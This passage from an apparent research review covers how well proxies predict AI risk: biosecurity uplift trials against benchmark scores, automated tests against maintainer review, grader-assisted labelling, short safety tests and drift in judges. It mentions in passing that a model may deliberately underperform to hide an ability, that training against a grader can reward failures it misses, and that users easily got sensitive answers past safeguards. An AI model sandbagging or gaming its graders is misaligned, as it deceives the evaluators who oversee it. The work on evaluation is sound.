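The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing correctly, because it accepted any request that included the right materials, even alongside several wrong ones. That made practical skill look like the main obstacle. On the new count, 29 people could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. If all 60 had made the right choices and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory.

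Practical skill still mattered, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. How much protection a lack of practical skill provides is disputed. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, based on their team's laboratory experience, that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on this protection.

The length of a trial can also affect its result. For 21 of the 22 monitored steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. The AI group also finished one task, cell culture, about six days sooner. A longer trial might have turned that progress into more completed workflows, or people might have got stuck at the same late steps.

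A better benchmark can cover more of ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because benchmarks built on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of that work. The tasks still test the AI alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends that trials measure planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, which would show where a benchmark stops being informative.

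### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

The researchers chose the models in the trial for their strong benchmark scores. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters before the results came out: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows their median forecasts for completing the core workflow, along with the rates that the trial's designers assumed when choosing the sample size.

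| | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points | 1.3 |
| Trial designers | 18.8% | 40.4% | +22 points | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1 point | 0.8 |

A forecast of no difference would have been closer than any of the four forecasts. By a standard formula, the 95% interval for the true difference is about −10 to +7 points. All four fall outside it, though the superforecasters' only narrowly.

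The ratios are less conclusive. Only nine people completed the workflow, so the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes every forecast in the table. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* also pools all five tasks and estimates a ratio of 1.4 for a typical task, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Of the forecasts in the table, the virologists' was closest to 1.4, even though the virologists overestimated both success rates by much more than the superforecasters did.

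An obvious target-only baseline is the average of earlier uplift trials. The six ratios in Vaccaro and colleagues' table of past studies that were published before this trial began average about 1.65. That is closer to the trial's result than the forecasters' 2.3, but the trial was too small to show which is closer to the true ratio. The earlier trials also tested written plans and answers, not laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2025 laboratory study by Anthropic that found no evidence of uplift, but that study had only eight participants.

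The trial is strong evidence of a gap between benchmark scores and results, but only suggestive evidence of negative transfer, in which the scores make forecasts worse. METR says the trial implied a lower risk than most experts had inferred from benchmark results, which suggests that the scores did make their forecasts worse. But the forecasters also knew many other things, and Parry and colleagues didn't collect forecasts from people who hadn't seen the scores. The virologists may have gone wrong mainly by overestimating novices.

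Ignoring benchmarks could instead make the next forecast too low. After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030, both close to the old result. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and handle badly written prompts better. If these improvements raise the success rate substantially, a forecast that used the newer models' test results would be more accurate than one based on the old trial alone.

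### Trials in which the answer is clearer

METR (2026) describes its early 2025 trial, in which open-source software developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. This surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. If AI did slow developers down, a forecast of no effect was more accurate than any forecast of a speed-up, so the benchmark made forecasts worse to the extent that it led people to expect a speed-up. This is the clearest case of negative transfer here, although the evidence is METR's account of why people were surprised, not an experiment that varied what they knew.

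Benchmark scores would have helped predict the result of Zhang and colleagues' trial. The models did well on the benchmark questions, so someone who knew their scores would have predicted a large uplift, and the trial's interval of 2.63 to 6.87 rules out there being no effect. But the participants answered questions from the benchmarks themselves, so the trial shows only that a score can predict uplift when the trial and the benchmark use the same task, which is the easiest case.

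In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers worked with agents to reproduce the computations in scientific papers, a kind of task that AI models had already mastered on a benchmark. People working with agents finished sooner and recovered better from problems. A forecast based on the benchmark would have correctly predicted the direction of these effects, but the trial had only five participants, all co-authors, and covered only 20 papers.

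### Software that passes its tests

An automated score can also stand in for a person's judgement of finished work. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large software projects. The model's code passed the tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to add to the project, including the four that had passed every test. METR estimated that fixing each of those four would take a person 26 minutes on average, compared with 1.3 hours to do an average task from scratch.

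The reviewers were METR's own staff, so for a larger study METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for three projects in SWE-bench Verified, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate would become an adjusted score of 50%.

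On that scale, the automated scores averaged 24 points higher than the maintainers', with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR assumed the maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. This seems reasonable, because in a separate check the maintainers would have accepted such a change for only 1 of 27 issues.

These studies show a gap in level, and whether it harms a forecast depends on how the tester uses the score. Someone who used the raw test score to forecast the unadjusted acceptance rate would be off by about 35 points. The average of three randomly chosen reviews would typically be off by at most 29 points, so replacing even a few reviews with the raw score would make the forecast worse.

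A tester could instead subtract the average gap measured on earlier models. That would work well if the gap stayed the same, but METR found that the automated scores rose about 10 points a year faster than the maintainers'. A correction measured one year would then be about 10 points too small the next. The evidence for this trend is weak. The estimate has a standard error of 5.5 points, and it drops to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, when METR includes only the leading models. One of the three projects shows the opposite trend. Even a slightly outdated correction may predict better than the average acceptance rate of earlier models, which assumes that new models are no better than old ones. METR didn't compare the two forecasts, and it cautions that benchmarks remain useful for comparing models.

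### What this means for dangerous autonomous abilities

Developers use coding scores to judge how much a model could do on its own. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tracking progress on autonomous software engineering as an important part of the company's Preparedness Framework. The 24-point gap does not imply that such scores exaggerate the danger by about that much.

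Maintainers reject changes for poor style as well as for code that doesn't work. An agent breaking into a computer system would need working code, but it wouldn't need to follow a project's formatting rules. In METR's 2025 review, all four submissions that passed the automated tests lacked adequate tests of their own, but only one had a fault in its core function. The automated score could therefore be more accurate than the maintainers' verdict for a question about cyberattacks.

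The maintainers' standards matter more when the question is whether agents could take over a company's AI research, since badly written code becomes harder to build on as a project grows. But METR's reviews may understate what agents can do, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a rejected change. For this reason, METR doesn't interpret the gap as a fundamental limit on the models' abilities.

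### Benchmarks as conservative screens

Defenders of benchmarks can accept all these gaps and argue that a proxy that overestimates danger is still useful. If a model cannot answer the questions, it can hardly teach someone else to do the work. A low score would then rule out danger, and a high score would set an upper limit on it.

The trials give this argument some support. The laboratory trial found far less uplift than people expected from the models' knowledge, and maintainers accepted fewer changes than passed the tests. There is also some evidence from 2024, when models were weaker and generally scored below experts on biology benchmarks. Two trials from that year in Vaccaro and colleagues' table, one with 100 participants and one with 15 teams, found uplift ratios of 1.15 and 0.94, neither significantly different from 1. But small trials can easily miss a real effect. The 2025 laboratory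 trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

An upper limit has to hold for the people and conditions that matter, and benchmark scores can be too low for several reasons:

- A model may refuse to answer. On one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, they gave refusals a score of zero when they tested the models alone. Yet 90% of their participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.
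- The scoring may reject good work. OpenAI warns that software tests can be too strict, because their authors wrote them to check one particular solution.
- A model may deliberately do badly on a test in order to hide an ability.
- People may get more from a model over a long conversation than a single question reveals, and other companies may build tools that make it more useful months after its release.

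Even an accurate score doesn't set a limit on uplift. A model that answers only 30% of questions correctly could still raise novices' success rate on a hard task from 1% to 10%, a tenfold increase. A limit on uplift for novices also doesn't apply to everyone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they start with more ability, but that a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when they also have specialists and advanced equipment.

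Biology benchmarks stopped working as a screen once leading models scored above experts. METR notes that AI models overtake most new benchmarks within months, so the cost of a benchmark that is mainly useful for ruling out danger is spread over a short period. Its annual cost may then be similar to that of a trial.

Trials can also rule out a dangerous level of uplift, if their designers decide in advance what that level is. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning a trial so that it has a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a concern, and give a ratio of 5 as an example. The laboratory trial couldn't exclude a doubling, but its upper limit of 2.62 makes a fivefold uplift unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models.

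### Choosing a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so even an expensive trial uses a harmless task in place of the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to test how well such a task works. Experts rate each task on 18 characteristics, including the expertise it needs, its use of biology, the coordination involved and the potential scale of harm. A formula combines the ratings of the harmless task, p, and the dangerous one, t, using weights w that reflect each characteristic's importance:

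similarity = Σ(w × p × t) / (Σ(w × p) × Σ(w × t))

Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks and estimate how the chance that a harmless task is a valid proxy rises with similarity. The proposed curve is

probability of validity = 1/(1 + e^(−β₀ − β₁ × similarity))

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the method with made-up values of 0.75 for β₀, 1.59 for β₁ and 0.78 for the similarity between a pair of tasks. These values give the harmless task an 88% chance of being valid. With the same β₀ and β₁, a task with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance, so a bad match would lower the estimate by only 20 percentage points.

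The similarity formula also needs correcting, because doubling all the weights halves the similarity while the tasks and the relative importance of their characteristics stay the same. Cosine similarity, a standard measure, avoids this problem. With equal weights, it gives the two tasks in the illustration a similarity of 0.90, even though their ratings for the potential scale of harm are 0.2 and 0.8. Only trials can establish whether that difference affects how much AI helps people, and therefore whether it matters.

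The looser of the paper's two standards for a valid proxy, given in its appendix, is the minimum correlation of 0.25 mentioned earlier. To distinguish such a correlation from zero, researchers would need about 62 pairs of uplift measurements, or 124 in total, and the paper's table of past studies has nine. Those pairs would give only one overall correlation. To fit the curve, researchers would need a separate correlation for each pair of tasks, so they would have to repeat both trials with several models or groups of people.

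The stricter standard, in the main text, is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25:

R² = 1 − (squared error using the proxy)/(squared error using the average target result)

The second error comes from a forecast that ignores the proxy, so this standard directly tests for negative transfer. A negative R² means that the proxy made the predictions worse, and an R² of 0.25 means that it reduced the squared error by a quarter. A tester could apply the same standard to benchmark scores, but would have to calculate the average from earlier trials only, because the tester won't yet know the new trial's result.

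## Dividing the budget, limiting the harm and rechecking the proxy

A proxy that predicts better than the average of past results may be worth using, but a tester still has to decide how much of the budget to spend on it and how long to trust it. This section's evidence on simulations and searches comes mostly from artificial test functions, while its evidence on graders and short tests comes from statistical theory and evaluations of AI models. The worked examples are made up.

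### Spending in small steps

A tester who knows little about a proxy can start by paying for a small batch of paired results and some extra proxy results. The tester should then spend each further sum on whichever type of result most reduces prediction error on held-out target results per dollar.

Van Rijn, Schmitt and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Efficient Trade-offs in Multi-Fidelity Response Surface Modeling*, show how to estimate those reductions without running anything new:

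1. Start with the results already collected, such as 75 proxy results and target results for 30 of the same inputs.
2. Draw many smaller sets from them at random, with different numbers of target and proxy results.
3. Fit the combined model to each smaller set and measure its error on the target results left out.
4. Fit a plane to all these errors:

log₁₀(mean squared error) = α + βₜ × (number of target results) + βₚ × (number of proxy results)

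Each β is the change in the logarithm of the error from one more result from that source. Suppose βₜ is −0.02, βₚ is −0.005, and a proxy result costs a tenth as much as a target result. One more target result would lower the logarithm of the error by 0.02. Ten proxy results cost the same and would lower it by 0.05, so the tester should buy proxy results for now. If βₚ is positive, the tester should stop buying proxy results because more of them make the prediction worse.

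Van Rijn and colleagues found that extra proxy results could raise the error even at correlations between the sources as high as about 0.8. However, their combined model fixed the rescaling factor ρ at 1, so estimating ρ might have made those proxies more useful.

Their own, slightly different rule is to buy target and proxy results in the ratio βₜ to βₚ, whatever a proxy result costs. In three of four examples, this led to roughly the lowest error the extra budget could achieve. In the fourth, they bought 17 target results and 7 proxy results, although more proxy results would have helped more. The plane mostly reflected the errors at small sample sizes, where target results had mattered most. Fitting the plane only to the largest samples or refitting it after each batch should reduce this problem.

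In a safety evaluation, each held-out target result may be a noisy rate from a few dozen transcripts, so a small difference between the two sources means little.

### How many outputs people should label

For automated graders, a formula gives the best split. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, consider a tester who runs a cheap grader on every output and gets an expensive label for a random share of them, p. The tester then combines the two with prediction-powered inference (PPI). For a fixed budget, the error is lowest when

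p = √(c × E/(V − E))

Here c is the price of an automated grade divided by the price of an expensive label, E is the mean squared difference between the grader's score and that label, and V is the variance of the expensive labels. If E is as large as V, all the money should go to expensive labels.

The grader in the running example is wrong on 9.2% of outputs, so E is 0.092, while V is 0.090. By this formula, the tester should ignore the grader. But the tester can first convert the grader's verdicts into probabilities. A flagged output has a 53% chance of being unsafe, and an unflagged one has a 2% chance. Using these probabilities as scores lowers E to 0.057. The table shows the results if the tester knows E and V exactly.

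| Price of a grade relative to an expert label | Share of outputs that experts should label | Budget needed, compared with expert labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 67% |
| 1% | 13% | 74% |
| 10% | 42% | 98% |
| 20% | 59% | 114% |

If an expert label costs $10 and a grade costs a cent, a budget of $1,000 can pay for about 98 expert labels and 2,300 grades. This gives a typical error of 2.5 points, compared with 3.0 from spending it all on 100 expert labels. About 2% of the money goes to the grader, well below Toal's 10% minimum for engineering simulations.

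In the last row, the formula still recommends using the grader, although expert labels alone would cost less. This is because the formula compares each split with paying for both a grade and an expert label on every output. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) instead compares using a grader with buying human labels alone. The grader saves money only if

(√A + √(c × D))² < t × (1 − t)

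where t is the failure rate and A and D are the variances that one human label and one automated grade contribute. With tuned PPI in the running example, the grader has to cost less than about a ninth as much as an expert label. Most graders easily meet this condition when people do the labelling, but not always when a larger model does. Grading PaperBench with o3-mini costs about a thirteenth as much as with o1, so a grader as inaccurate as the one in the example would save little there.

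A real tester has to estimate E and V. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated them from comparisons between other chatbots. They then estimated how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's, using verdicts from a Gemini model as the expensive labels and a small Gemma model as the cheap grader. To reach a typical error of 5 points, their best method needed about 40% of the budget required with expensive labels alone. The improvement was smaller when they instead used the first 200 expensive labels to estimate E and V. Many safety testers don't have 200 expert labels, and in the running example, 200 labels would give a typical error of 2.1 points even without a grader.

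*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a check on how the budget is split. The expensive labels' share of the budget should equal the share of the variance that comes from having so few of them. In its example, GPT-4.1 nano graded answers to 1,000 prompts and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, labelled 50. The shortage of GPT-5 labels caused about 90% of the uncertainty, but they took less than half the budget, so spending more of it on them would have made the estimate more precise. The researchers kept the split because it ranked systems correctly 94% of the time at a fourteenth of the cost of using GPT-5 throughout.

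A tester with several automated graders also has to choose between them. The method in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) relies mainly on the cheapest ones when the budget is small and adds more expensive, more accurate ones as the budget grows.

### A search that can fall back on the target

A bad proxy can do lasting damage to a search. Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2023) show this in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources* by searching for the maximum of a six-variable test function. Their proxy was an unrelated function, and each proxy query used a fifth as much of the budget as a target query. Over 100 repetitions, an ordinary search using both functions on average never caught up with a search using only the target, probably because it used too much of its budget finding out that the functions were unrelated. Even when a proxy query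 used four-fifths as much of the budget as a target query, one ordinary method spent 82% of its budget on the proxy.

Their robust version runs a target-only process beside the combined one. Each round goes as follows:

1. The target-only process proposes an input to test with the target.
2. The combined process proposes an input and a source, which may be the proxy.
3. The software checks two conditions. The combined model's standard deviation for the target's value at the target-only process's input must be no more than a limit, c₁. The combined process's query must also provide enough information about the maximum for its cost, at least c₂.
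4. If both conditions hold, the software runs the combined process's query. Otherwise, it runs the target at the input that the target-only process proposed.

When the software accepts the combined process's query, the target-only process has no real result for its own input. It uses the combined model's prediction instead, which must therefore be precise.

Mikkola and colleagues prove what they call a "no harm" theorem. The *regret* of a search is the gap between the true maximum and the best target result it found. If c₁ = ε/√(−2 ln(1 − q)), then

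regret of the robust search ≤ regret of the target-only search + ε × max(T × M × d^(T+1), 2)

T is the number of target queries the budget covers, d is the number of input variables, and M measures how strongly a small change in the data can affect later choices. The robust search gets one more target query than the target-only search. The bound holds with probability close to q if the functions are smooth enough. For ε = 0.1 and q = 90%, c₁ is about 0.05.

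The proof assumes that the target and proxy values together follow a Gaussian process, and that the tester knows its covariance, including how the two sources are related. It also assumes that the functions and the rule for choosing the next query are smooth. A tester rarely knows how a proxy is related to the target, and if the combined model makes wrong predictions with low uncertainty, the limit on its standard deviation offers little protection. The bound also grows very fast. With six variables and ten target queries, d^(T+1) is more than 360 million, which makes the bound too large to be useful. Mikkola and colleagues acknowledge that it is useful only in the first few rounds.

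The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is. With the unrelated proxy, the robust search performed about as well as the target-only search, and with a related proxy it was faster. In another test with three proxies, the ordinary searches sent about 40% of their queries to proxies that were irrelevant or not worth the budget they used, while the robust searches mostly avoided them. This caution can slow the search when a proxy is good. In a task of tuning a machine-learning model, with an excellent proxy that used a tenth as much budget per query as the target, one robust search fell behind its ordinary counterpart in the second half of the budget.

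### Letting the proxy choose what people label

A proxy is safer if it only helps decide which outputs people label. Suppose a grader flags 1,520 of 10,000 outputs. Experts label 25 of the flagged outputs and find 13 unsafe, then label 25 of the others and find 1 unsafe. The raw failure rate is 14 out of 50, or 28%. This is far too high as an estimate for all 10,000 outputs, because half of the labelled outputs came from the flagged group, which makes up only 15% of the total.

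To correct this, the tester weights each label by the number of outputs it represents. That is 1,520/25 = 60.8 for a flagged output and 8,480/25 = 339.2 for any other:

(13 × 60.8 + 1 × 339.2)/10,000 = 11.3%

This estimate is unbiased however poor the grader is, as long as the tester picks randomly within each group. In the running example, its typical error is 3.0 points, compared with 4.2 for labeling 50 outputs chosen at random from the whole set and 3.4 for tuned PPI with the best weight. But each failure that experts find among the unflagged outputs adds 3.4 points to the estimate, so a single wrong label there changes it a lot.

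If every output has its own chance of selection, the tester gives more weight to outputs that were less likely to be picked. Berrada and colleagues use a formula that also allows for the pool shrinking as the software removes outputs from it. If the tester labels M of N outputs, the weight of the output picked at step m is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

where q is the probability with which the software picked that output at that step. If all the remaining outputs were equally likely, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1.

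Sampling outputs in proportion to the square root of their predicted chance of being unsafe works better than sampling in proportion to the chance itself. In the running example, experts would then label flagged outputs about 4.7 times as often as the others. With yes-or-no labels, sampling in proportion to the predicted chance has the same variance as random sampling even if the predictions are accurate, because the few failures with low predicted chances get very large weights.

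Berrada and colleagues, whose method cut the median error by 32%, also tried using the small model that chose the test items to fill in the missing answers. This worked well for one model on a hate speech dataset but otherwise did much worse, because errors in the small model's answers went directly into the estimate.

Their method failed once, because of wrong labels. Of the 45 items on which the evaluated model had the largest losses, 75% were mislabeled. Removing the 136 items with the largest losses solved the problem. Testers who use this method should therefore have a second expert check any label that strongly affects the result.

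A tester normally gets only one run, so Berrada and colleagues also estimate the error by resampling the weighted results. Their approximate 95% intervals for the squared error contained the true value 88% of the time overall and about 94% of the time in most runs with at least 100 labels.

A tester can also choose which outputs to label and still use the grader's scores in the estimate. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) recommends getting more human ratings for the kinds of output where the grader predicts those ratings poorly, and shows how to calculate the number needed. The gain depends on knowing where the grader is unreliable. In a test on human-labeled answers to questions, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that choosing outputs by the grader's stated uncertainty was only slightly better than choosing them at random, because that uncertainty varied little.

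### Short safety tests

A tester can also save money by running only some of a benchmark's questions. The full benchmark is then the target, and the proxy is a prediction based on how older models answered the questions. The target-only baseline is the score on a random sample of the same number of questions.

Researchers often choose the questions with *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams. In its usual form,

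probability of a safe answer = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's overall safety, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates safer models from less safe ones. The software estimates a and b from older models' answers. The most informative questions have a large a and a difficulty close to the new model's θ. An adaptive test updates its estimate of θ after each answer and uses it to choose the next question.

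In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted this formula to 192 models' answers to 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks. They found three broad abilities and built a fixed test of 25 questions for each. For models left out of the fitting, the table compares the errors of these tests with those of randomly chosen questions.

| Ability | Error with 25 chosen questions | Error with 25 random questions |
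|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 |

On three of the eight benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. The advantage shrank as the tests got longer, and with 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight.

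Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, report similar savings for rankings. On AIR-Bench 2024, six of the 5,694 questions were enough to rank new models with a correlation of 0.91 with the full benchmark. Where choosing the questions helped, it cut the number needed for a correlation of 0.90 by 80% to 99.9%. But on HarmBench, random questions worked just as well. On SafetyBench, about 556 random questions were enough to reach 0.90, while the adaptive method reached only 0.82 with 3,000. A random sample of 3,000 reached 0.97, so using the older models' answers made the ranking worse.

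In both studies, the new models came from the same pool as the older ones. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) ran a harder test on general benchmarks, fitting the methods to weaker models and testing them on the strongest 30%. A plain random sample beat every method except one, which adds a correction similar to PPI's. When old and new models were similar, random sampling and the corrected method were significantly worse than the other methods. A tester therefore has to judge how much a new model resembles the old ones to know which approach will work better.

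*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) likewise found that new models on HELM Lite, a set of general benchmarks, were harder to predict than models held out at random, however the researchers chose the tests. Getting a few scores from the new model may help. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), this improved predictions of the model's other scores more than adding data from more older models did.

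A short test can also miss a new kind of failure. Both safety studies discarded questions that all or nearly all the models answered the same way. If every older model refused to help with a particular attack, the short test wouldn't include the question about it, and a new model that did help could still score well. An online summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* warns that future models will need their own calibration and validation.

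### When a validated proxy expires

Automated graders can also become less accurate when the models they grade improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three language models with three methods each, producing nine judges that pick the correct one of two answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems. The judges learned from the answers of weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and then graded the answers of stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%.

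All nine judges were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers graded those answers 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurately than judges trained on the weaker models' answers. On the weaker models' answers, the new judges were almost as accurate as the old ones, and some were more accurate. In further tests on three judges, continuing to train the old judge on new answers recovered about half to three-quarters of the lost accuracy.

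New questions were often a bigger problem than new models. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training, by up to 10.2 points. A safety tester should therefore recheck a judge after adding new topics, even if the evaluated model is the same.

These figures come from mathematics problems, but the results on MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects, were broadly similar. All the judges were specially trained, so the losses may differ for safety graders that rely only on a prompt. The study measures accuracy, which doesn't show how much a grader's bias changes.

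A proxy can also become outdated because the grader changes. The RAND experiments showed that a new prompt can greatly alter a grader's errors. A company that hosts a model may also change how it runs the model without changing its name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that stored answers can reveal such changes. They collected new answers to 500 questions from 16 hosted models and, by comparing them with earlier answers, correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. A tester could keep a few hundred outputs, regrade them regularly, and check whether more verdicts change than normally do between two runs.

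Training a model to score better with the grader is probably the most dangerous change, because it rewards failures that the grader misses. In the running example, the grader catches 80 of the 100 unsafe outputs in every 1,000. Suppose training removes 72 of those 80 but none of the 20 that the grader misses. The true failure rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, but the grader now catches only 8 of the 28 remaining failures, or 29%. It still wrongly flags 8% of safe outputs, so it flags 8.6% of all outputs. Correcting this figure with the old error rates gives an estimated failure rate of 0.8%, less than a third of the true rate.

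Choosing the best of many versions by the grader's score has a similar but usually weaker effect. Anthropic's study of safety training reduced this risk by using a benchmark that the AI agents had never seen to choose each winning method.

### A recheck procedure

A tester should recheck a proxy before relying on it again if any of these things happens:

- A new generation of models arrives, or a developer changes a model's safety training.
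- The grader's model, prompt or settings change, or its verdicts on stored outputs do.
- The evaluation adds new topics, languages or types of question.
- A developer trains a model on the proxy's scores or uses them to choose between versions.
- A new target result falls outside the prediction interval.

The number of fresh pairs needed depends on how large a change in the bias the tester needs to detect. For the grader in the running example, the table shows how many pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, if the tester knows the old bias exactly.

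| Change in the bias | Fresh pairs needed | Typical error of the same expert labels used alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 70 | 3.6 points |
| 5 points | 280 | 1.8 points |
| 3 points | 780 | 1.1 points |
| 2 points | 1,750 | 0.7 points |

By the time a tester has enough labels to confirm that an old correction is still roughly right, the labels alone give a precise failure rate. Checking an old correction is therefore rarely worthwhile for a single estimate. It makes more sense if the tester will use the correction many times, for example to follow one model through dozens of small updates. A reasonable procedure for a grader is:

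1. Experts label at least 50 randomly chosen outputs from the new model without seeing the grader's verdicts. The sample has to include outputs that the grader didn't flag.
2. The tester calculates the failure rate from these labels alone, and again with cross-fitted PPI using only the fresh pairs.
3. The tester compares the grader's bias on the fresh pairs with its old bias. With 50 pairs, the standard error is about 4 points, so only a change of more than about 8 points stands out. If the change is that large, the tester discards the old correction. A smaller difference doesn't show that the old correction still works.
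4. If the tester wants to reuse the correction, experts keep labelling until they reach the number in the table for the largest change that the tester can tolerate.

The tester should return to the target-only baseline if PPI doesn't give a smaller error than the expert labels alone, or if the labels include too few failures to tell. When failures are rare, PPI may need hundreds of labels to match the baseline's error. The tester should also return to it if a developer has trained the model on the grader's scores and nobody has collected fresh pairs. The grader can still help choose which outputs experts label, as long as the tester weights the results.

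Each new pair of proxy and target results requires another large training run if the proxy is a small model, or another human trial if the proxy is a benchmark standing in for one, so a tester may get only one or two pairs a year. Before each new target result arrives, the tester can record two forecasts, one using the proxy and one using only the average of earlier target results. If the proxy forecasts have the larger total squared error after several results, the tester should go back to using the average and keep recording the proxy forecasts until they become more accurate.
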